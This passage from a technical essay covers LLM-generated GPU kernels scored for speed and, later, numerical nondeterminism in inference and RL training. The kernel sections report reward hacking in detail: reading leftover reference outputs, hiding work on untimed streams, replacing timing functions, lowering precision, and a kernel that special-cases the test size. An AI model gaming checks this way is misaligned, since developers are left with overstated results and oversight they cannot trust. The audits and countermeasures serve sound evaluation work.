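The designer lists a small "base set" of interactions between robot and environment that are enough for the task, such as how the wheels move the robot and how light reaches its camera. The simulator models these, though not very precisely. Its other features are by-products of how the programmer built it. The designer varies these features at random from trial to trial, so much that a controller's only practical strategy is to ignore them. The designer also varies the base set, but only enough to cover the likely differences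 between the model and reality. A controller that does well in nearly every trial can't be relying on any one version of the simulator.

Jakobi and colleagues tested this at Sussex with a robot that hung from a frame and carried a camera. It had to move toward a white triangle and ignore a rectangle of the same width and height, under flickering spotlights that could change the brightness at any point by up to 100 percent. Evolution in simulation designed the control network and chose the few camera pixels it read. More than 50 controllers succeeded, each passing at least 30 trials in a row on the real robot. Only controllers that passed those trials counted as successes, so the figure does not show what share transferred from simulation to the real robot, but it does show that the method could work repeatedly on a real machine.

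The noise makes the search harder. Jakobi and colleagues expect a controller to need more trials in such a simulator than on the real robot, though the simulator's speed more than makes up for this. The number of generations also depended on the kind of network. Two conventional designs took at least 6,000, while many controllers of a newer design, modeled on the diffusion of gases in the brain, took fewer than 500. If the base set varies too much, no controller can do well and nothing evolves.

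The method also tightens the limit that Bird and Layzell saw in simulation, because a search can rely only on interactions in the base set.

Domain randomization applies the same idea to training neural networks for robots. For each simulated episode, the training program chooses new values for properties such as friction, mass, motor delay, lighting and surface texture. Textures and lighting often vary widely, like Jakobi's by-products, because the network should ignore them. Friction and mass usually vary around measured values, like the base set. If the ranges are wide enough, the network can handle the real robot as another variation.

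The randomization ranges are hard to choose, because the real robot may fall outside ranges that are too narrow, while a network trained on ranges that are too wide may learn only slow, cautious behavior or fail to learn at all. Randomization also cannot remove an error that every version of the simulator shares. For example, varying an aircraft's mass and speed would not have stopped Feldt's programs from exploiting the overflow, because a large enough braking force could still roll over to zero. The designer would have had to vary how the simulator stored the force, and had no reason to do so before the search exposed the fault.

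## Language models that write GPU code and are paid for speed

Feldt's search scored its brake programs in a simulator and exploited the simulator's faults. Since early 2025, developers have used language models to write GPU kernels and rewarded the models for speed. These kernels run on a real GPU, so there is no simulator to exploit, but a harness still has to check each kernel's answer and measure its run time.

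### How a harness scores a kernel

Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run, but few programmers are good at writing them. Much of the work on automating kernel writing uses KernelBench, a benchmark with 250 tasks. Each task is a piece of code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The language model has to write a faster equivalent in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. A hundred tasks are single operations, such as a matrix multiplication, another hundred are short sequences of operations, and fifty are complete networks.

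The harness runs the PyTorch code, called the reference, and the new kernel on the same random inputs. The two outputs rarely agree in every bit, because the kernel may add numbers in a different order, so the harness accepts small differences. A common rule is

|y − r| ≤ τ + τ|r|

for every output y and matching reference value r, where τ is the tolerance, often 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴.

A program that launches a kernel doesn't wait for it to finish, so the harness has the GPU record the timing. The GPU keeps launched work in a queue called a stream. The harness puts one marker in the stream before the kernel and another after it, and the GPU records when it reaches each. If the outputs pass, the score is the speedup, the reference's time divided by the kernel's. A kernel that takes half as long as PyTorch scores 2.

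### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced a system that produced such kernels by evolution, described in *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025). Language models first translated the PyTorch code into a working kernel. In each later round, a prompt showed up to five earlier kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, and four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o) proposed new ones for the harness to test. Producing a kernel cost about $15 and took less than two hours.

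Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times on common PyTorch operations, but the figures in its report were lower for most tasks. The best kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch in 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times among those. Speedups exceeded 50 times on a few tasks. Sakana also released more than 17,000 kernels that had passed its correctness check, so outsiders could run them.

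One user measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had claimed a speedup, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. Sakana's report now credits the user @main_horse with helping to discover that the system had cheated. According to the report, the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a small percentage of cases.

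By February 24, Sakana had admitted that the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, apologized, and promised a revised paper, according to a statement quoted in Halfacree (2025), *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. Its chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the real gain would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

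Sakana did not describe the memory exploit in detail, but Halfacree mentions kernels that reused results from an earlier PyTorch run. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update by the benchmark's makers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists a common hack that fits this description. The kernel does nothing, and the harness reads the kernel's output from memory where the reference has just left the correct answer. This can happen because software often reuses a freed block of memory without erasing it, so a block that the programmer assumes is empty still holds the earlier data.

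In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which introduced a stricter benchmark called robust-kbench. They first ran an updated system, with newer models, on the 200 KernelBench tasks that are not complete networks. The average speedup was 3.13. When they left out the tasks they considered contaminated, it fell to 1.49, within the range Ha had given.

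That drop reflects wasteful reference code as well as cheating. They removed nearly 90 tasks, most of them because the reference was wasteful. Others were removed because the correct outputs were all close to zero or barely depended on the input, so a kernel could pass without doing the work. One task with a wasteful reference multiplies a diagonal matrix by another matrix B. The reference builds the whole diagonal matrix, nearly all zeros, and carries out a full multiplication, although scaling each row of B by one number would be enough. A kernel that only scales the rows ran 51 times as fast as PyTorch. Its answer is correct for every input, so the speedup is due to a badly written reference rather than cheating.

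Robust-kbench tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting states, measures its running time in more than one way, and covers the calculations used to train a network as well as those used to run it. Its tasks come from practical programs, such as a small digit classifier and a Llama language model. The system still achieved speedups of up to 2.5 times on these tasks.

### Three attempts to count the exploits

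The highest published rate comes from a model trained by reinforcement learning. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) first trained a language model, which they do not name, to write working CUDA code, using examples from other models and then its own successful attempts. In the last stage, they showed the model two earlier kernels with their scores in each prompt and rewarded it according to the speedup of its new kernel on an NVIDIA A100.

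Li and colleagues reported an overall speedup of 18 in their first version, in which 82 of the 250 generated implementations (32.8 percent) exploited a loophole in the timing. After they closed this loophole and several others, the mean speedup was 3.12 and the median 1.42. The median is a better guide to a typical kernel because the mean still includes tasks with wasteful reference code, such as the diagonal-matrix task, where the speedup was 64.

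NVIDIA counted exploits while building its benchmark *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026). The team took 235 problems from 124 AI models and had a group of AI agents optimize them on B200 GPUs. For each problem, several agents worked independently and submitted their code to a harness, and the valid solutions became starting points for the next round. Automatic checks and a language model that read the code rejected 589 of about 4,060 submissions (14.5 percent) for reward hacking. The paper does not name the models behind the agents.

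| Kind of exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Computing with lower precision than the task called for | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the harness's timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hiding work on a stream the harness does not time | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning a stored result | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the newest of the three studies, measures how much of the reported speedup remains after stricter checks. It tested seven models on H200 GPUs: GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model wrote five kernels per task, without feedback, and the fastest correct one counted.

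The evaluation differed from the usual procedure in two ways. It tested the kernels on inputs the models had not seen, and it let PyTorch use TF32, a faster mode that multiplies float32 matrices with fewer fraction bits. The average speedup of GPT-5.5, the best model, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were on average slower than PyTorch. Most of this drop came from allowing TF32, which made the baseline fairer. The TF32 change alone affected 21.2 percent of the tasks, the hidden inputs alone 11.6 percent, and both together another 2.4 percent.

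Zhang and colleagues then audited the 453 kernels that passed the hidden tests and still beat PyTorch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both read all of them and flagged the same six as hacks. A manual review cleared two of the six because they only fixed the size of a loop in advance, which is a standard way to make a kernel faster. The paper still refers to six remaining hacks in places, but its final count is four.

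Even the count of four depends on debatable judgments. One kernel, for a network that processes sequences, starts the network's memory at zero, where the reference uses random numbers. After 512 steps the difference is too small for the test to detect, and the kernel gains only 2 percent in speed. Another kernel pairs each target value with a row of a table instead of a column, and passes because the two averages are almost equal on random data. This could easily be an honest mistake, especially as the task supplies one target for each row.

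The audit probably missed some faulty kernels too. Claude alone flagged eight others, which Zhang and colleagues describe as containing incorrect algebra that happened to stay within the tolerance. The four are therefore not a full count of errors, and they are not a clean count of cheating either.

The rates in the three studies are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues counted one implementation per task from a model whose training had rewarded the loophole, which makes successful tricks more common. NVIDIA counted every submission, including failed attempts. Zhang and colleagues audited only kernels that had already passed stricter tests. All three studies show that a harness written without such exploits in mind can badly overstate a model's skill.

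### What the exploits depend on

Most of the exploits depend on the harness. In the timing loophole that CUDA-L1's model found, a kernel put its work on a second stream while the harness timed only the main one, so the clock stopped early even though the GPU did as much work as before. Some implementations returned an object that looked like a finished output but did its calculation only when the harness compared it with the reference, after the timing was over. GitHub users, not the researchers, noticed the second exploit.

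Other implementations from the same model shrank the task, for example by processing a smaller batch than the reference did. Others stored an output with the memory address of its input, and returned it when a new input arrived at the same address. The stored output should fail the comparison, but in a few cases it was close enough to pass. NVIDIA's agents sometimes replaced the functions that read the clock. These exploits have little to do with the physics or arithmetic of a GPU, and none would make a program faster outside the test.

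Leftover memory is different because the kernel passes by using something the hardware actually holds. NVIDIA found a related case involving CUDA Graphs, a feature that records a series of GPU operations once and then replays it with little overhead. One kernel ran on a stream that the recording did not cover. The first pass calculated the right output and passed the check, but the recording was empty, so the timed replays did nothing. Lin and colleagues call this type of exploit particularly sophisticated, but it could equally have started as a mistake, since forgetting to pass the stream along is enough to cause it.

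Lowered precision, the most common kind in NVIDIA's count, also uses a real property of the hardware. A kernel that should calculate in float32 uses the faster float16 and converts the result back. If the error stays within the tolerance, the harness doesn't detect the change. Whether this is cheating depends on the task. NVIDIA allows it where the result meets a tight tolerance and has the right format, because some problems don't need all of float32's digits. Zhang and colleagues go further and run PyTorch itself in a lower-precision mode, because people commonly run it that way on recent GPUs.

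One of the four hacks from the audit relies on underflow, as Foerster's linear network does. The task is to calculate the running product of each row of a table, with 32,768 random numbers between 0 and 1 in each row. Each new number divides the product by about 2.7 on average, so the product underflows to zero after roughly a hundred numbers. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that fills the output with zeros beforehand and stops working on a row once the product reaches zero. The kernel ran 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch.

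This kernel is better described as an optimization that saves time only on certain data, though Zhang and colleagues count it as a genuine hack. Zero times any finite number is zero, so the kernel gives the right answer for any row of finite numbers multiplied from left to right. It gives a wrong answer only if an infinity or an invalid value comes after the product has reached zero, an exception noted in the GPT-5.5 judge's assessment. With larger inputs the product would not reach zero, and the kernel would lose its speed advantage but remain accurate.

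In their clearest example of cheating, which did not involve rounding, the task was to apply ReLU to a large table of random numbers between 0 and 1. ReLU changes only negative numbers, so the correct output equals the input. GPT-5.5's kernel checked whether the table was the size used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged, for a reported 374-fold speedup. For any other size, it ran a proper ReLU kernel.

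### Kernels tuned to one chip

Code that depends on particular hardware is often just well engineered. A fast kernel divides its work to suit the number of threads, amount of fast memory and special units of a particular GPU. Li and colleagues tested how well such tuning transfers by running kernels they had optimized for the A100 on four other NVIDIA GPUs.

| GPU | Mean speedup | Median speedup | Largest speedup | Working kernels, out of 250 |
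|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 3.12 | 1.42 | 120 | 249 |
| H100 | 3.85 | 1.32 | 368 | 250 |
| L40 | 3.13 | 1.31 | 182 | 248 |
| RTX 3090 | 2.51 | 1.18 | 114 | 242 |
| H20 | 2.38 | 1.34 | 63.7 | 247 |

As expected, the median speedup is highest on the A100, the chip the kernels were made for, and lower on the other chips, mostly near 1.3. The mean is higher on the H100 than on the A100, but a single kernel with a speedup of 368 adds almost 1.5 to the H100 mean. Without the best kernel on each chip, the mean would be about 2.4 on the H100 and 2.7 on the A100. So most of the gain transfers to other chips, and some of it is specific to the A100.

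The kernels mainly lost speed when they were moved to other GPUs. A few stopped working, most often on the RTX 3090, a consumer card, though Li and colleagues do not explain why. Thompson's tone circuit, by contrast, began to give wrong answers when it was moved, because it relied on its chip for correct answers, not just for speed.

The same kind of dependence appeared in algorithms found by AlphaTensor, a system that Google DeepMind presented in 2022. It used reinforcement learning to search for new ways to multiply matrices, and in one experiment the reward included the measured running time on a particular chip. The algorithms tailored to an NVIDIA GPU gave less of a speedup on Google's TPU, a chip designed for neural networks, and vice versa. Such algorithms use fewer multiplications but more additions and data movement, and chips differ in how long each of these takes.

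The kernels' relative speed depends on the number format as well as the chip. On the tasks with short sequences of operations, GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 0.85 times PyTorch's speed in float32 with TF32 switched on, and 1.63 times in bfloat16. Zhang and colleagues explain that the H200 multiplies matrices twice as fast in bfloat16, but its memory is no faster. Moving data therefore takes a larger share of the time, and the kernels save time mostly by combining several operations into one pass, which reduces data movement.

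### What each check catches and misses

Li and colleagues now counter hidden streams by waiting for all of them to finish before stopping the clock. NVIDIA's harness forbids extra streams, which also rules out some legitimate ways to run work in parallel. Neither rule stops a kernel from returning a stored answer or replacing the clock. To counter those tricks, NVIDIA moves each input to a new memory address before every timed run and checks that the timing functions are unchanged. It also requires the output to be an ordinary, finished block of numbers, which prevents a kernel from delaying the calculation until the result is needed.

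Comparing a kernel's speed with the limits of the hardware does not require knowing which trick it used. The shortest possible time is

T = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / memory bandwidth).

Stanford's lab gives the example of multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices in bfloat16 on an H100. This takes about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do at most 990 trillion per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes only 0.029 milliseconds, so the arithmetic sets the limit, and any result faster than 0.138 milliseconds must be wrong.

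The same calculation would have exposed the ReLU shortcut. Reading and writing a table of that size takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on an H200, so a legitimate 374-fold speedup would be possible only if PyTorch took a full second. But the check would miss a kernel whose shortcut gives only a modest speedup, because its runtime would stay above the limit. The check could also flag a kernel that legitimately skips zeros, because NVIDIA's tool calculates the limit from the sizes of the inputs and ignores their values.

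Hidden inputs test whether a kernel computes the right function. Zhang and colleagues use the original random numbers, then the same numbers multiplied by 3, multiplied by 0.01, and with their signs reversed. Reversing the signs caught the most failures, including the ReLU shortcut. Scaling the numbers exposed unintentional errors, such as a variance formula that subtracts two nearly equal numbers and loses most of its significant digits.

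They kept the input sizes fixed because good kernels are often written for one size. Varying the sizes, as robust-kbench does, catches kernels that work for only one size, but it would miss the ReLU shortcut, which switched to a correct kernel whenever the size changed. Hidden values miss errors that average out, such as confusing rows with columns. A future model could also learn to pass the four sets of inputs, because they are fixed and public.

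All these comparisons depend on the tolerance, and no setting suits every task. Adding up a million float32 numbers in a different order can produce an error of about 10⁻⁴ by Zhang and colleagues' estimate, and several such steps in a row can raise it to 6 × 10⁻⁴. When they tightened the tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, GPT-5.5's success rate on single operations fell from 99 to 83 percent. Its average speedup on the remaining tasks rose from 0.90 to 1.25, but only because the stricter test had removed many tasks with long sums, where its kernels were slow. A looser tolerance rejects fewer legitimate kernels but also accepts more low-precision ones.

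A harness could also run a kernel twice on the same input and compare the outputs bit by bit. That would expose a kernel whose output depends on leftover memory, provided the memory had changed between the runs. It would not detect the ReLU shortcut, which gives the same wrong answer every time, and it would reject legitimate kernels whose threads add their partial sums in whatever order they finish.

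The most realistic test is to run the kernel inside a complete program, such as a language model answering requests, and time the whole program. A kernel that only exploits flaws in how a benchmark measures time then brings no benefit, as the user who measured a slowdown with Sakana's code discovered. However, such tests are slower and give less information about where an error lies. They might also miss a kernel with too little precision, because neural networks tolerate small inaccuracies.

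Many developers therefore also have a language model read the code. Lange and colleagues tuned three such reviewers for robust-kbench, and these classified between 73 and 82 percent of kernels correctly on small test sets. In the KernelBench-Verified audit, GPT-5.5 and Claude both flagged six kernels as suspicious, but GPT-5.5 flagged another 34 that Claude passed. Most of these 34 involved unusual inputs such as invalid values. Such reviewers can help find suspicious code, but they are too unreliable to make the final decision.

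Another approach is to give the model less to exploit. KernelBench's usual prompt includes the code that generates the test inputs, which shows that they are all positive. For the four tasks with confirmed hacks, Zhang and colleagues removed that code and the exact sizes from the prompt, then had the model write new kernels. None of the new kernels contained the old exploit. They did not do this for the whole benchmark because someone would have to write a new description for each task, and because kernels must be written for specific sizes to be fast.

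### The objection that these are ordinary bugs

A skeptic can attribute all this to bad test code. When Sakana's result turned out to be wrong, Lucas Beyer of OpenAI blamed a subtle error in Sakana's code, and the timing loophole in KernelBench disappears once the harness waits for every stream. Some of the largest speedups come from badly designed tasks. In three KernelBench tasks, the operations cancel out so that the correct answer is always zero. One replaces all positive numbers with zero and then all negative ones. GPT-5.5 detected this and returned zeros, for reported speedups of 71, 34 and 235 times. Those kernels are correct, and the only fault is in the benchmark.

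The skeptic is right about each individual case. Explaining a kernel that passes because a harness reads the wrong memory requires no new kind of machine behavior. Nor do we need to assume that a model meant to cheat. Zhang and colleagues call the ReLU shortcut deliberate because it checks for the exact test size, but the prompt had told the model what the inputs would be, and the code alone cannot show what the model intended.

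A benchmark bug matters more when an optimizer can exploit it. An engineer who accidentally wrote a kernel that did nothing would be puzzled by its speed and look for the mistake, but a search would keep that kernel as its best candidate so far, and reinforcement learning would make similar kernels more likely. This is how one oversight in KernelBench's timing affected a third of CUDA-L1's first results. KernelBench's developers report that when they patch known exploits, new ones appear, often harder to detect.

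The US standards agency NIST similarly concludes that the scoring functions of AI evaluations in general have to resist gaming by the models under test, which is especially hard when those models can write and run code. In addition to using automatic checks, NVIDIA has a person review every kernel before adopting it as a new baseline.

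## Language models whose answers depend on how the arithmetic is done

Language models run on GPU kernels, and two kernels that perform the same operation can round differently. The differences are tiny, but they can change a model's answer.

### How a rounding difference becomes a different text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, but it can also pick the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding or setting the temperature to zero. Greedy decoding removes the deliberate randomness, so the same prompt should always give the same answer.

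Greedy runs of the same model often produce different text. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*) shows where two such runs diverged. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the second, after the same text, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 percent, so the first run continued with "know" and the second with "have".

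The model computed in bfloat16, a coarse format in which neighboring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. The first two probabilities are in the ratio e^0.125, so their underlying scores also differed by 0.125. The two scores were probably neighboring bfloat16 numbers in the first run and tied in the second.

Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so once the runs had produced different words, they were continuing different texts and could diverge as much as answers to two different prompts.

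### Why other people's requests matter

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, disputes the common explanation that such differences arise because GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order. It quotes a version of this explanation from Yuan and colleagues. Some kernels do add partial sums in the order they arrive, but the kernels used to generate text almost never do. When the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, it got identical bits every time.

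It traced the variation to batch size instead. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. With a large batch, a kernel can give each row of numbers to one of the GPU's cores, which adds up the whole row. With a small batch this would leave cores idle, so the kernel splits each row among several cores and combines their partial sums, which changes the order of the additions.

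A kernel is batch-invariant if it returns the same result for a row however many other rows are in the batch. Most fast kernels are not. In one demonstration, the company multiplied a row by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows, and some results differed by as much as 1,669. (The running totals in that calculation can reach about a billion, where neighboring float32 numbers are 64 apart.)

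A server that received exactly the same requests again would give the same answers. But users can't control what other people send, so to each user the answers seem to vary at random.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, with greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The 992 must have split many more times after that, since the most common answer appeared only 78 times.

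The company then rewrote the three kinds of operation in the model that add up long lists of numbers, so that each always groups its additions the same way. Attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, was the hardest. A typical kernel divides the earlier tokens into as many equal parts as it needs to keep the GPU busy, for example splitting 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250. The new version fixes the size of each part, so 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

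The fix reduces speed. Generating 1,000 short texts with a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. The fix also doesn't make different kinds of GPU produce the same results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a system that does, by building all of its arithmetic from the fused multiply-add instruction that the floating-point standard defines.

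### Benchmark scores under twelve configurations

Yuan and colleagues measured how much such differences affect published test scores. They ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding. Two were reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. They tested each model in twelve configurations, combining two types of NVIDIA GPU (the A100 and the L40S), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores across these configurations for AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

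| Model | Accuracy, bfloat16 | Accuracy, float16 | Answer length, bfloat16 | Answer length, float16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 points | 5.74 points | 9,190 tokens | 5,990 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 points | 6.00 points | 9,349 tokens | 7,822 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0 | 211 tokens | 48 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 1.30 points | 119 tokens | 50 tokens |

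In float32, all of these figures were zero. The largest figure is a standard deviation of 9.15 points across twelve scores, so the highest and lowest scores must be at least 17 points apart, which on this test means at least six problems. The paper's abstract describes that standard deviation as "up to 9% variation", which sounds like the gap between the best and worst scores.

The small number of problems exaggerates the effect. If a model had an even chance of solving each of 30 problems, its score would have a standard deviation of about 9 points by chance alone. So changing the configuration altered the first model's score about as much as sampling new answers would have. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, more than 90 percent of the same model's bfloat16 answers diverged at some point across configurations, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 1 point.

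Reasoning models are more sensitive to how the arithmetic is done because they write much longer texts and their two most likely next tokens are often nearly tied. The length comparison is not quite even, since Yuan and colleagues allowed the reasoning models up to 32,768 tokens and the others up to 2,048.

Drawing tokens at random and averaging many runs reduces the problem. The first model's average AIME score in bfloat16 had a standard deviation across six configurations of 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem and 0.4 points with 64. For greedy decoding, the researchers recommend float32, which doubles memory use and running time compared with bfloat16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to float32 just before each multiplication. It uses 34 percent less memory than full float32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of its answers diverged.

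### Two programs that should agree

Small numerical differences cause more problems during reinforcement learning, where two programs usually share the work. An inference engine built for speed, such as vLLM, generates the answers. A training program then recomputes the probability of every token and uses the gradient to make the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely.

The engine and the trainer load the same weights but use different kernels. The engine also produces tokens one after another, while the trainer processes the whole text in parallel. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) explains that they may also round at different points, if one rounds an intermediate result to bfloat16 and the other keeps it in float32.

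Let π(y) be the probability that the trainer calculates for an answer y, and μ(y) the probability that the engine calculates. The training method needs an average over answers drawn from π, but the answers come from μ. The standard correction multiplies each answer's contribution by the importance ratio

ρ(y) = π(y) / μ(y).

Weighting each answer y by ρ(y) gives the average the method needs, because for any quantity f, the sum of μ(y)ρ(y)f(y) over all answers equals the sum of π(y)f(y). An answer that is 1.5 times as likely under the trainer as under the engine gets a weight of 1.5.

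The ratio for an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small disagreements compound. If the trainer's probability were 1 percent higher on each of 1,000 tokens, ρ would be about 21,000. Real disagreements partly cancel, but a few answers can still receive very large weights and dominate an update. Practical methods therefore cap the ratio or discard answers whose ratio is too high, although this makes the average slightly wrong. Many weight each token by its own ratio, which keeps the weights smaller but ignores how the mismatch affected the preceding text.

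The same numerical disagreement affects some tokens much more than others. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive the ratio for a single token as

k = p + (1 − p)e^ε,

where p is the trainer's probability for the token and e^ε is the trainer's odds, p/(1 − p), divided by the engine's. If the trainer's odds are twice the engine's, k is 1.01 for a token with p = 0.99 and 1.9 for one with p = 0.1. A fixed cap on k therefore acts mainly on tokens the model is unsure of, so Yu and colleagues cap e^ε instead.

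They also found that very large values of ε are far more common in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. A rounding difference can change which subnetworks a token goes through, and the two programs then run different parts of the model.

### Training runs that collapse

In *When Speed Kills Stability*, Liu, Li and Fu (2025) blamed the mismatch for reinforcement learning runs that improve for a while and then collapse. Collapses can also have other causes, such as badly chosen settings or reward hacking.

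*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) separates the causes with an inference engine called VeXact. VeXact uses the trainer's own model code and batch-invariant kernels, so its probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics twice, once with vLLM and once with VeXact. The vLLM run began to deteriorate after step 280, and its score on AIME problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached 0.534.

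The same pattern appeared in a model of 1.7 billion parameters trained with GRPO, a popular method that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. Reward fell to nearly zero after about 1,665 steps with vLLM but stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. Further runs with different random seeds gave the same result. This is good evidence that numerical disagreement alone can ruin a training run, at least on mathematics and with models of these sizes.

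Most of the differences in probability behind these failures are tiny, but on a few tokens one program's probability is nearly three times the other's. In one example, vLLM continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer's most likely continuation was a colon and a line break.

### Float16, correction weights and matched kernels

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed switching from bfloat16 to float16 in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*. Float16 has three more fraction bits, so its rounding steps are eight times as fine. Its narrow range is less of a problem at this stage because earlier training has already settled the typical size of the model's numbers. To stop small gradients from underflowing, the trainer multiplies them by a large factor and divides it out later.

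The test used 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved in 20 to 80 percent of its attempts. A sound training method should bring the model's accuracy on these problems close to 100 percent. Where the table gives two figures, each comes from a different software framework.

| Method | Format | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without correction | bfloat16 | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
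| GRPO with a capped ratio for each token | bfloat16 | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
| GRPO, discarding answers with a high ratio | bfloat16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Basic method with the plain importance ratio | float16 | 99% | Stable |

With float16, the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller, and the choice of training method hardly mattered. Running only the inference engine in float32 also prevented collapse, but made inference nearly three times slower.

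Float16 reduces the disagreement but does not remove it. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, both reasoning models still gave quite different answers across configurations in float16. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that switching to float16 did not prevent collapse in their runs, and that capping the ratio for each token was the only correction that did. In Qi and colleagues' bfloat16 runs, that method failed, but discarding whole answers worked. The two groups used different models and problems, so neither correction seems reliable in general.

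Correction weights also leave what Qi and colleagues call the deployment gap. The weights correct the average that the trainer works with, but the finished model is still tuned to the trainer's arithmetic, and the inference engine that runs it for users does the arithmetic differently. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) proposes judging each update by whether it improves the model as the inference engine runs it.

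Matched kernels remove both the biased average and the deployment gap. Thinking Machines Lab used its batch-invariant kernels to make its trainer and engine match exactly, and its training run then went smoothly without any correction. The same run collapsed with ordinary kernels and no correction. Jiang (2026), in *IsoExec*, describes a shared software layer with the same aim. Matched kernels slow generation, however, and they can't fix a mismatch caused by different weights. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) points out that many systems save time by letting the engine keep generating text with an older copy of the weights while the trainer updates its own.

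Carefully tuned corrections can work nearly as well as matched kernels. In the VeXact experiments, capping the ratios of single tokens and rejecting whole answers with a large total mismatch gave nearly the same results as exact agreement. But the researchers could judge the corrections against VeXact's results, and most developers have no such reference.

### Whether optimization widens the gap

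Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch grew before every collapse. Background noise from rounding alone should stay about the same size throughout training. By the time of a collapse, one program could assign a token a probability near 1 while the other, using identical weights, assigned it a probability near 0. Qi and colleagues suspected some bias in the optimization but did not test the idea.

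Zhang and colleagues tested whether the size of the updates matters. While they trained a 4-billion-parameter model, the mismatch began to rise at about step 300, just as accuracy collapsed. The mismatch stayed small when they made each update a tenth as large. So it depends on the weights that training has produced as well as on the number format. They hypothesize that training can move a model into regions where small numerical errors have large effects.

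Zhang and colleagues sum the mismatch over all the tokens in an answer, so longer answers raise it even if the disagreement per token stays the same. The average answer roughly tripled in length at around step 100. This probably contributed to the mismatch but can't fully explain it, because the mismatch began to rise sharply about 200 steps later. Zhang and colleagues use the jump in length as a warning sign and start reducing the size of the updates some time after it, which stabilized training in both models they tried.

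A study from October 2026 points the other way. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, split the disagreement on each token into two parts by also running the trainer with the engine's older weights:

log π_new − log μ_old = (log π_new − log π_old) + (log π_old − log μ_old).

The first bracket is the effect of stale weights, and the second is purely numerical. With an engine that stored its numbers in 8 bits, the second bracket stayed near 0.02 throughout training, about 2 percent of a token's probability. With stale weights, the first bracket grew a hundredfold because each biased update pushed the trainer further from the engine, which made the next update more biased.

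These results do not rule out the growth that the other two groups saw. Li and colleagues trained models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters for only 40 steps, so that they could take measurements before any collapse. The numerical gap may well stay constant early in training and widen later. Settling the question would require measuring the same split over hundreds of steps, in a run that eventually collapses.

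### Whether a model has learned to use the differences

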